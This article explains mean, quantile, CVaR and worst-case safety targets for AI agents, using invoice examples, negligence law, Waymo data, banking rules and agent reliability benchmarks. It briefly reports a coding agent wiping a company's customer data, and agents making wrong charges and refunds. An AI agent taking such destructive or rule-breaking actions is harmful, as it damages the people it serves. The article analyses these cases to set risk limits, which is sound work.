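# Choosing mean, quantile or worst-case safety targets for AI agents

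## What a safety target for an AI agent says

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or using tools. Its mistakes can therefore do more harm than a wrong answer on a screen, and whoever deploys one has to decide how much harm is tolerable. A safety target expresses that decision as a numerical limit on a measure of the agent's harm. There are several such measures, and which of two agents is safer can depend on the measure used.

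In April 2026 a coding agent at the company PocketOS wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. (@Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, discusses what seems to be the same incident and calls the loss temporary.) An operator who wants to keep using such an agent has to decide which number must stay below which limit. The number could be the average damage per task, the share of tasks on which the agent destroys something, the average damage on its worst tasks, or the largest loss it could cause with its access.

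### Agents, losses and specifications

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) defines an agent as a system that takes an input, which for a language model is a prompt, and returns an output and a trace. The trace is a record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the code it ran. Two runs on the same input may differ, so the agent maps each input to a probability distribution over traces and outputs. A loss function assigns a number L to each trace, and higher is worse. Since L depends on the trace, an agent can finish its task perfectly and still incur a loss, for instance by leaking a customer's address along the way.

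Choosing L takes judgement, and researchers do it differently. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds up the losses from every step of a workflow, while Shabadi and Alur take the largest loss that any agent in a chain incurs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) grades each rule violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and counts only the worst one in each task. On that scale, a loss of £2,000 and a loss of £50,000 may both score 1, in which case no target based on those scores can distinguish them. L also depends on when the loss is measured. If PocketOS did get its data back, its loss on the day was much larger than its loss a week later.

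A safety specification states in writing what a system may and may not do, including how often it may fail. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) takes its examples from civil aviation. One limits frequency by requiring that the failure not be expected to happen in the lifetime of all the aircraft of one type. Another uses no probability and requires that no single fault cause a catastrophe.

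Suppose a firm wants an agent to process invoices and has three candidates. Agent A loses £10 on 5% of tasks. Agent B loses £2,000 on 1 task in 10,000. Agent C loses £50,000 on 1 task in 10 million. They lose nothing on all other tasks.

### The criteria and their formulas

A mean target limits expected harm, the average loss weighted by probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i\;\le\; m$$

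Here the $\ell_i$ are the possible losses and the $p_i$ are their probabilities. Under this target, the agent may cost at most m per task on average. Agent A's mean is 0.05 × £10 = £0.50, B's is £0.20 and C's is £0.005. The safety score of Rabanser and colleagues also has this form. They multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the product from 1. They leave the score out of their overall reliability average because, they say, safety violations are a tail phenomenon.

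A mean target limits how often large losses occur. If losses are never negative and their mean is at most m, the probability of losing t or more is at most m/t (Markov's inequality), so an agent with a mean loss of £0.50 can lose £10 or more on at most 5% of tasks. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a mean target guarantees little beyond this limit. For any frequency below m/t, they construct a loss that meets the target and exceeds t that often. The loss they construct is either one large amount or zero, as with the three invoice agents.

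A quantile target limits the loss that only a stated fraction q of tasks may exceed:

$$Q_{1-q}(L)=\min\{z:\;P(L\le z)\ge 1-q\}\;\le\; t$$

When q is 1%, the quantile is the loss 99% of the way through the tasks, ranked from smallest loss to largest. People in finance call this number value at risk. It is £10 for agent A. For B and C it is zero, because more than 99% of their tasks cause no loss.

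Engineers often write the same requirement as a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of a bad event:

$$P(L>t)\;\le\; q$$

A limit on a quantile is equivalent to a chance constraint, which limits how often losses exceed a set amount (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008, *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*). For example, the 99% quantile of an agent's losses is at most £10 exactly when at most 1% of its tasks lose more than £10. Entesari and Fazlyab impose a chance constraint when they retrain language models. They limit the share of safety examples on which retraining lowers the model's probability of giving the safe reply by more than a set amount. In their main experiments, the limit was 5%.

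Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss within the worst fraction q of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(L)=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q Q_{1-u}(L)\,du=\min_c\Big\{c+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big]\Big\}\;\le\; s$$

The integral averages all the quantiles in the tail, and the minimum on the right gives the same number but is easier to compute. For agent B, the worst 1% of tasks consists of the 0.01% that lose £2,000 and another 0.99% that lose nothing, so the average is £2,000 × 0.0001 / 0.01 = £20. The same calculation gives £10 for A and £0.50 for C. The CVaR of several combined risks is also never more than the sum of their separate CVaRs, which isn't always true of quantiles. Pan and colleagues use a related measure that gives extra weight to the largest losses in the tail.

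Many texts write CVaR as the average loss given that the loss is at or above the quantile, and Shabadi and Alur print that expression as equal to the integral. The two are equal when losses are distributed continuously, but can differ when a single loss value has substantial probability, as zero does for an agent that usually loses nothing. Agent B's 99% quantile is zero and every task's loss is at or above zero, so the shortcut averages over all tasks and gives £0.20 instead of £20. Sarykalin and colleagues warn against this reading, and *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) has a small example where the shortcut gives 20 and the correct answer is 30.

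The symbol α also means different things in different papers. For the worst 5%, Shabadi and Alur write α = 0.05, where α is the worst fraction, while Sarykalin and colleagues write α = 0.95, where α is the confidence level. The phrase "the worst 5%" avoids this ambiguity.

A worst-case target must hold for every case in a stated set S, whatever its probability:

$$\sup_{x\in S} L(x)\;\le\; w$$

The symbol sup means the least upper bound, in practice the maximum. A case x is a task together with one outcome of the agent's random choices. If S contains everything the three agents might do, their maxima are £10, £2,000 and £50,000. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) sees the appeal of this approach as not having to specify probabilities. The drawback is that there may be no acceptable design. His example is a structure facing storms, floods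 and earthquakes, where perhaps no design guarantees survival in every event.

Much therefore depends on S. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that nuclear engineers list the worst events they consider credible, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design for those. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) similarly scores an agent by the probability that a run is safe, counting only runs inside a stated budget. A score of exactly 1 means that every run inside the budget is safe, but a run outside it could still be harmful.

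### Four rankings of the same three agents

| Criterion, per task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Safest to least safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | £0.50 | £0.20 | £0.005 | C, B, A |
| 99% quantile | £10 | 0 | 0 | B and C tied, then A |
| CVaR, worst 1% | £10 | £20 | £0.50 | C, A, B |
| Maximum | £10 | £2,000 | £50,000 | A, B, C |

No two rows rank the agents in the same order. An operator would reject only agent A with a limit of £0.30 on the mean, only B with a limit of £15 on the CVaR of the worst 1%, and only C with a limit of £5,000 on the maximum.

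The stated fraction matters as much as the criterion. At the 95% quantile all three agents score zero, since even A loses nothing on 95% of its tasks. CVaR over all tasks is the mean, and it approaches the maximum as the fraction shrinks towards zero, so the ranking has to change somewhere in between. For these agents, B overtakes A as the most dangerous once the fraction falls below 2%. C passes A at 1 task in 2,000 and passes B at 1 in 400,000. An operator who picks "the worst 1%" because it is a round number therefore unintentionally ranks B as more dangerous than A.

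*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, treats the criteria as different kinds of assurance that cannot replace one another. An agent can meet a limit on expected cost and still cause a rare catastrophe. The criteria also depend on different inputs. Chance constraints and CVaR depend on the quality of the probability estimates, while a worst-case guarantee depends on how well the set of conditions it covers is justified.

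### What the probability covers

"1 task in 10,000" can mean different things depending on which sources of randomness it counts. Some tasks are harder than others, so the chance depends partly on which tasks arrive. It also varies between runs of the same task, because a language model samples its output at random. Shabadi and Alur include both sources by drawing an input from the distribution of inputs and then a trace from the agent. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* fixes the prompt and the environment, so only the model's sampling is random.

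The difference can change the number a great deal. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take the CVaR over a model's sampled responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. (They work with rewards, so their bad tail is the low one.) If agent B fails at random, with the same probability on every task, this method gives a CVaR of £20 for each task and an average of £20. If B instead always fails on one kind of invoice, which makes up 1 task in 10,000, and never on any other, then that kind has a CVaR of £2,000, the rest have zero, and the average is £0.20. Pooling all tasks and all runs gives £20 in both cases. In the second case, a specification that says only "CVaR of the worst 1%" could therefore mean either £20 or £0.20.

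The operator may also be unsure of the agent's true failure rate. Suppose testing leaves the operator 95% sure that B fails on 1 task in 10,000, with a 5% chance that the true rate is 1 in 100. The probability of a loss on the next task is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006, and expected harm rises from £0.20 to £1.19. The unlikely higher rate accounts for £1.00 of that. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead state separately how safe the system is (say, less than one failure in a billion hours) and how confident the assessor is (say, 95%). Both practices are defensible, but they give different numbers for the same agent. The doubt also does not average out over many tasks, because the higher rate, if true, applies to all of them.

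### Per task and per year

A probability also needs a reference period, the amount of time or use it covers, such as one task, one flight hour, one year or a building's 50-year life. Rabanser and colleagues quote aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which includes a period. They also quote a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵ for SIL 4, the strictest level in an industrial safety standard, but give no period for it. Readers cannot compare the two figures without knowing whether the second is per hour or per use.

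If each of N independent tasks fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^N\;\approx\; Np \quad\text{when } Np \text{ is well below } 1$$

Suppose the firm processes 100,000 invoices a year. For agent C, Np is 0.01, and the exact probability of at least one failure in a year is 0.995%, so the firm loses £50,000 in about one year in a hundred. For agent B, Np is 10, which is the expected number of failures a year and too large to be a probability. The chance of a year without any failures is about 1 in 22,000.

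Applying the criteria to the whole year's loss changes the picture:

| Criterion, per year | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | £50,000 | £20,000 | £500 |
| 99% quantile | about £51,600 | £36,000 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of years | about £51,800 | about £38,700 | £50,000 |
| Maximum | £1 million | £200 million | £5 billion |

B has the worst CVaR of the three per task but the best per year. Over a year, A's many small losses add up to an almost fixed total, B's losses partly even out, and C's stay as uneven as they were. C's quantile also jumps from zero at 100,000 invoices a year to £50,000 at 101,000, because the chance of a loss rises just above 1%.

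All of this assumes that failures are independent, but agents that run on the same model may well fail together. Np is still an upper bound on the probability of at least one failure, whatever the dependence, but the tail can get much worse. In the extreme case, one hidden fault makes agent B fail on every task in a year or on none. The mean loss is still £20,000 a year, but it now comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £200 million, and the CVaR of the worst 1% of years rises from £38,700 to £2 million.

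The number of losses expected per year also depends on whether they are counted for one firm or for the developer. One firm running C can expect a loss once a century, while a developer who supplies C to a thousand such firms can expect ten a year. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that minor risks may become intolerable when everyday AI replicates them on a vast scale.

### Why structures are a useful comparison

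Structural engineers also had to choose between safety criteria. A building code sets how likely a beam may be to fail, and that choice affects everyone who walks under it. In Duke University's course notes, *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), load and strength are both uncertain, and the design must keep the probability that load exceeds strength below a target. This is a chance constraint, which engineers usually restate as a reliability index, the number of standard deviations between average behaviour and failure. The notes also show how to choose the target by minimising the cost of construction plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure, which is an argument from expected harm. The people who wrote the codes had to defend particular numbers in print, where others could object to them.

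## The case for limiting expected harm

The argument for a mean target begins with how a careful person should choose between gambles. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability. The most important condition here is independence. Someone who prefers gamble X to gamble Y should still prefer X if a coin toss decides whether they play, because the coin affects both gambles in the same way.

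Rankings by CVaR can break this condition. Agent A's average loss on its worst 1% of invoices was £10 and agent B's was £20, so A looked safer. Suppose the firm then gives the agent only a random quarter of its invoices, and the rest cause no loss. A still loses £10 on 1.25% of all invoices, which is enough to fill the worst 1%, so its CVaR stays at £10. B's falls to £5, so B now looks safer, although neither agent has changed. A's mean loss is two and a half times B's in both cases.

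If each extra pound of loss matters as much as the last, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected loss. Cost-benefit analysis applies this by pricing the possible outcomes, weighting them by probability and comparing the total with the cost of prevention.

Means are also easy to add. The expected harm of a year's tasks is the sum of the expected harms of each task, even if failures are related. If the N tasks are independent, with mean loss μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread), the total also becomes more predictable:

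$$\frac{\text{spread of the total}}{\text{mean of the total}}=\frac{\sigma\sqrt{N}}{N\mu}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{N}}$$

Agent A causes an average of £50,000 of harm a year, and this varies by only about £700, so a firm can budget for it. Agent C averages £500 a year with a standard deviation of £5,000, so its mean is a poor forecast of one firm's losses. An insurer covering a thousand firms that use Agent C would expect to pay £500,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about £158,000. The mean is therefore a better guide for the insurer than for a single firm, as long as the agents don't all fail together.

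### The barge case

American negligence law has a well-known version of this reasoning. In January 1944 a tug's crew readjusted the lines holding a tier of barges to a New York pier, and the barges soon broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

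The court had to decide whether her owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is liable if

$$B < P\,L$$

The right-hand side is expected harm. If a precaution only lowers the probability from P₁ to P₂, then by the same reasoning, the comparison is between B and (P₁ − P₂)L.

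Hand put no numbers into his formula. He ruled only that the owner had to have a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being absent. He left open whether one had to be there at night.

*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents. B becomes the burden of safeguards such as content filters, human oversight or a ban on creating certain sub-agents. The paper also proposes that an AI system's own risk assessments could serve as evidence of P and L. That seems optimistic, because Rabanser and colleagues found no noticeable improvement on one of their two benchmarks in how well agents' confidence separates successes from failures.

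### From expected harm to a target probability

Hand's test determines whether to take a single precaution, and repeating it for each further precaution determines how low the probability of failure should go.

Suppose a failure costs H, and getting the failure probability down to p costs c × ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each tenfold cut then costs the same amount, c × ln 10, or about 2.3c. The total expected cost is

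$$T(p)=c\,\ln\frac{1}{p}+pH$$

and it is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{c}{p}+H=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{c}{H}$$

(The second derivative, c/p², is positive, so this is a minimum. It applies when H is larger than c.)

If each tenfold cut in p costs £230,000, c is about £100,000. With H at £100 million, the best p is 1 in 1,000. Cutting p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 removes £900,000 of expected harm, which is more than the cut costs, so it passes Hand's test. The next tenfold cut fails because it costs the same but removes only £90,000 of expected harm.

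| Cost of a failure, H | Best failure probability | Spending on safety | Expected harm that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £10 million | 1 in 100 | £460,000 | £100,000 |
| £100 million | 1 in 1,000 | £690,000 | £100,000 |
| £1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | £920,000 | £100,000 |

Under a mean criterion, the allowed probability of a failure falls in proportion to the harm it would cause, so disasters must be rarer than nuisances. Starting from expected harm therefore leads to a limit on probability, much like a chance constraint. Structural engineers justify some of their targets by minimising the same kind of sum.

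The probability here covers the whole period that the spending protects. If that period is ten years and p is an annual probability, the target becomes c/(10H), or 1 in 10,000 a year in the £100 million case.

The result also depends on how fast the cost of safety rises. Suppose each tenfold cut in the failure probability p costs ten times as much as the one before, so that reaching p costs k/p for some constant k. The best p is then √(k/H). A failure 100 times as harmful justifies a target only ten times as strict, and the remaining expected harm is ten times larger. A developer who applies this criterion correctly will therefore accept more risk if the last few cuts are very expensive.

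### Waymo's averages

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses averages to defend its safety record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its safety page reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That amounts to 841 fewer crashes over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rate is 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

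Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to make them more comparable with its own. The human rates exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that last correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The serious-injury comparison isn't corrected for unreported crashes.

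Waymo estimated that its cars, driving about four million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. Delaying deployment would therefore also lead to injuries. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that compared deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's model, early deployment prevented more harm.

This is strong evidence that replacing an average driver with a Waymo car reduces injuries on the roads where Waymo operates. Total harm also depends on how much people travel. At these rates, injury crashes would rise overall if the service added more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced. Waymo puts the threshold at a rise of over 80% in total miles, which doesn't follow from its figures. The average also combines very different results. Waymo's injury crashes are 96% below the human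 benchmark at intersections, but only 48% below it for front-to-rear crashes.

Before release, Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough by making a safety case, which is a structured argument that no unreasonable risk remains. It doesn't claim that the averages prove the cars safe enough. Its cars have also driven too few miles for a statistically useful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

### What an average can hide

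One weakness of averages is that good outcomes can offset bad ones. Suppose agent B saves the firm £1 on every invoice. If the firm counts savings as negative losses, B's mean loss is −£0.80, and its failure rate could rise fivefold, to 1 in 2,000, before the firm stopped saving money on average. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says developers may make this argument in court, claiming that the benefits of AI agents dwarf even large-scale risks. The paper warns against accepting that developers can predict the benefits accurately while their lawyers insist that nobody could have predicted the harm.

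An operator can prevent this by limiting harm alone and counting benefits separately. Even then, the average doesn't show who is harmed. The firm's mean is the same whether B's £2,000 errors all fall on one small supplier or are spread across all its suppliers.

A different problem arises when people use an average success rate as a stand-in for safety. Consider two agents that each succeed on 80% of attempts. One always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has an 80% chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues separate such agents with a measure of outcome consistency, the average over tasks of

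$$(2p_t-1)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the success rate on task t. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. If every task has to succeed five times running, the first agent manages 80% of them and the second 33%.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The team used only 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline set because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing and changed the format of data.

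Their twelve metrics fall into four groups:

| Group | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changes in the environment, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration (whether stated confidence matches the success rate), separation of successes from failures, and a score combining both |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule violation, severity of violations |

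Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Most agents performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

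Safety improved more. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the team's online summary of the results, reports that severe violations persist and recommends minimum scores for consistency and safety before deployment. The team considers a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for an agent that works without human review.

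These results come from two benchmarks with one software set-up each, and a language model judged the violations. Twenty-six customer-service tasks are far too few to estimate how often rare, expensive events happen.

Google researchers found a similar gap on much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Under a stricter score, a model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The same five models averaged 86% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

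Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. The researchers also chose their original prompts because at least one of five models had failed them, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary use. The test also covers only single answers, while agents string many steps together. With a 97% success rate at each step, independent errors and no chance to correct them, an agent would fail more than half of 23-step tasks.

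This shows that average accuracy per attempt is a bad proxy for expected harm, but it doesn't refute a mean target. An operator who knows which invoices an agent gets wrong can send those to a person and avoid the loss, but can't do this when the failures are random. The mean loss of the whole process, including the human checks, reflects that difference.

### Pricing the catastrophe

Defenders of the mean reasonably reply that a correctly priced loss already accounts for rare disasters. Agent C had the lowest mean because the firm priced its failure at £50,000. If losing £50,000 in one day would bankrupt the firm, then the true cost is the value of the firm and the jobs in it. Once that cost exceeds £5 million, C's mean rises above A's £0.50, making C the worst of the three. Expected-utility theory uses the average badness of outcomes, which needn't be proportional to the money lost. On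 this view, someone who wants extra weight on the tail has probably left something out of the loss function.

The reply works when somebody can put a finite value on the worst outcomes. Suppose instead that an agent has a 1 in 10 chance of losing £10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing £100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds £1 to the mean loss, so the mean is infinite. An analyst who ignores losses above £1 million gets a mean of £6, and one who ignores losses above £1 billion gets £9. The formula p = c/H also fails when losses have no upper limit, because the permitted probability p goes to zero as H grows.

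Irreversible losses cause a different difficulty. Suppose a firm can repeatedly stake all its capital on a gamble that triples it or wipes it out, with equal probability. Each round raises expected capital by half. After ten rounds, expected capital is about 58 times the original, but the chance that the firm still exists is 1 in 1,024. The average across many such firms is high because the few survivors' gains outweigh all the bankruptcies, but a bankrupt firm gets no share of those gains. A defender of the mean can answer that ruin should count as a much larger loss than the capital itself. That is right in principle, but the estimate of that loss then has to include every future opportunity that ruin closes off.

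Some harms have no agreed price. Hand's variables are hard to quantify even for a barge, as the legal publisher Justia notes in its commentary on the case, and a barge at least has a market value. If one assessor prices an agent's worst failure at £10 million and another at £10 billion, the formula gives 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in 100,000 for the second.

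## The case for limiting the tail

The tail is the bad end of the loss distribution, and a tail target limits either a quantile or CVaR, the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. People who prefer tail targets to a mean target argue that severe harm is concentrated in the tail and that a widely used agent will eventually reach it. A quantile target needs a threshold and a frequency, but it doesn't require putting a cost on the losses beyond the threshold. Two assessors who put the cost of an agent's worst failure at £10 million and £10 billion can therefore still agree that losses above £1 million should happen on at most 1 task in 10,000.

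### How much of the harm is in the tail

The worst fraction q of tasks accounts for this share of expected harm:

$$\frac{q\times\mathrm{CVaR}_q(L)}{\mathbb{E}[L]}$$

The worst 1% of invoices account for 20% of the harm from agent A and all of the harm from agents B and C.

A strict enough mean target would limit the tail too. If losses are never negative and their mean is at most m, the CVaR of the worst fraction q is at most m/q. An operator who wants to keep the CVaR of the worst 1% below £15 could therefore limit the mean to £0.15. But that limit would rule out agent A, whose mean is £0.50 and whose CVaR is only £10. Pan and colleagues object to average-based limits on agents because a limit strict enough to catch rare failures may also penalise ordinary behaviour.

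Rare failures happen many times in a large deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine that one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, but about a hundred such prompts would turn up among ten billion in deployment. If each did £10 million of harm, the total would be £1 billion, but the mean harm would be only 10p per prompt.

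It is less clear how often the mean misleads people who compare real models. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven language models. Three models, two of which were also among the eleven, scored the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean risk score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower average over the worst 5% of prompts (3.50 against 3.78). *SHARP* concludes that averages conceal worst-case behaviour. However, this is the only one of the 55 pairs that the two measures rank differently, and the worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, too few to separate some neighbouring models. The measures probably diverge more when failures are rare and large, as with agents B and C, than on prompts that researchers chose because they were sensitive.

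### What a quantile ignores

Suppose a fault raises agent B's occasional loss from £2,000 to £2 million. B's 99% quantile stays at zero, but the CVaR of its worst 1% rises from £20 to £20,000.

A quantile target also creates a bad incentive. Suppose one agent loses £100 on 2% of tasks, and another loses £1 million on 0.9% of tasks. The first has a 99% quantile of £100, and the second has a 99% quantile of zero. A developer who has to keep the quantile below £50 must reject the first agent but could ship the second, even though its mean loss is £9,000 per task, compared with £2 for the first.

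CVaR is never smaller than the quantile for the same fraction, so a CVaR limit of £15 on the worst 1% also guarantees that at most 1% of tasks lose more than £15. A quantile limit doesn't guarantee the same limit on CVaR, as both examples show.

To use CVaR, though, an operator must put a value on the largest losses. The gamble with an infinite mean loss, for example, has a 99% quantile of only £100, but its CVaR is infinite too. An operator who can say where unacceptable harm begins, but not how much worse it could get, is better off with a quantile. CVaR also provides no information beyond the probability of a violation when the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If that probability is p, the CVaR of the worst fraction q of outcomes is p/q (or 1, if p is larger than q).

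### Adding risks together

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen and two co-authors proposed a general test for risk measures in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They call a measure coherent if it has four properties. Here, ρ(X) is the risk number that a measure assigns to an uncertain loss X.

- **Monotonicity:** if X is never larger than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Translation:** adding a certain loss k adds k to the risk, so ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) + k.
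- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every loss by a positive number a multiplies the risk by a, so ρ(aX) = aρ(X).
- **Subadditivity:** combining two losses never gives more than the sum of their risks, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Quantiles have the first three properties but can fail subadditivity. Suppose two independent agents each lose £100 with probability 0.8% and otherwise lose nothing. Each loses nothing 99.2% of the time, so each has a 99% quantile of zero. The chance that neither loses anything is 0.992², or 98.4%, which is below 99%, so the 99% quantile of their combined loss is £100.

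For CVaR, the worst 1% of one agent's cases consists of the 0.8% that lose £100 and another 0.2% that lose nothing, for an average of £80. When the two run together, both fail in 0.0064% of cases and lose £200. The other 0.9936% needed to fill the worst 1% lose £100 each:

$$\frac{0.0064\times 200+0.9936\times 100}{1}=100.64$$

| Measure | Each agent alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
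| 99% quantile | £0 | £0 | £100 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | £80 | £160 | £100.64 |

A firm could therefore approve each agent under a quantile limit of zero and then run a pair that breaks the same limit. With ten such agents, the chance of at least one failure is 7.7%.

CVaR can't fail in this way, and the proof is short. CVaR is the minimum over c of c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/q. Let c₁ and c₂ be the values that give the minimum for X and Y. In every case,

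$$\max(X+Y-c_1-c_2,\,0)\le\max(X-c_1,\,0)+\max(Y-c_2,\,0)$$

Averaging both sides, dividing by q and adding c₁ + c₂ turns the right-hand side into the sum of the two CVaRs. The left-hand side becomes the formula for X + Y at c = c₁ + c₂. The combined CVaR is the minimum of that formula over all c, so it is at most the sum of the two separate CVaRs.

The proof doesn't assume independence. If the two agents shared a fault and always failed together, they would lose £200 in 0.8% of cases, and their combined CVaR would be £160, the sum of their separate CVaRs. An operator who doesn't know how the failures are related can therefore add the separate CVaRs to get an upper limit on the combined CVaR.

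Researchers disagree about how much quantiles' failure to be subadditive matters in practice. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, concludes from theory and simulations that quantiles are subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone doesn't justify a more complicated measure. But the paper is about financial risk, where prices move a little all the time. An agent that usually loses nothing and occasionally loses a lot looks more like the cases where subadditivity fails.

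Coherence also doesn't favour CVaR over the mean or the maximum, since those have all four properties too. Positive homogeneity is debatable, because a firm that could survive losing £1 million might go bankrupt if it lost £2 million, which would be more than twice as bad.

### How bank regulators changed their measure

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses on the assets they trade. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital standards, let banks calculate the amount from their own models, using the 99% quantile of losses over ten days. This capital was insufficient in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) lists several weaknesses of the quantile-based rules, including that they encouraged banks to take on tail risk.

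The committee had proposed in May 2012 to replace the quantile with expected shortfall, its name for CVaR. In 2013 it chose the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, which it expected to capture a broadly similar level of risk to the old 99% quantile. If losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.34 standard deviations for the tail average and 2.33 for the quantile. They differ more when large losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Agent B, for example, has a quantile of zero but a tail average of £8.

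The Basel Committee also expected the average of the worst 2.5% of losses to give more stable results than the 99% quantile, and often to be less sensitive to extreme outliers. With 250 trading days of data, only two or three days lie in the worst 1%, so the estimated quantile is itself close to an outlier, while the worst 2.5% contains about six days. Even so, a larger worst loss always raises the tail average and may not change the quantile.

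Before the crisis, the prices of some structured credit products (bundles of loans and similar debts) had hardly moved, so even a better measure based on those prices would have shown little of the risk. The committee therefore required banks to calibrate their calculations to the most severe 12 months in a record going back to at least 2005. It also stopped letting banks use their own models for securitisations.

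The committee was also concerned that banks had assumed losses in different markets would partly cancel out, when in a crisis they often didn't. It proposed averaging a bank's overall tail loss with the sum of the tail losses for each type of risk. With equal weights, the same rule would give the two £100 agents a combined figure of about £130, between £100.64 for independent failures and £160 for simultaneous ones.

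According to the Bank for International Settlements' summary *Revised market risk framework*, the final standards kept the shift to expected shortfall under stress. The Basel Committee revised the standards in January 2019, and the disclosure rules in its *DIS50 Market risk* that reflect the revision took effect on 1 January 2023.

The trade publication Risk.net reported in *In-depth introduction* that regulators still wanted to use the quantile for back-testing, which compares a bank's past forecasts with its actual losses. A quantile is easier to check than a tail average, though some people found the choice odd. Checking a quantile only requires counting how often losses exceeded it, while checking a tail average also depends on the sizes of those few losses.

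### Training language models on their worst responses

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, a reward model trained on human preferences scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score. Some researchers have added a limit on average harmfulness, but harmless responses can offset harmful ones in an average.

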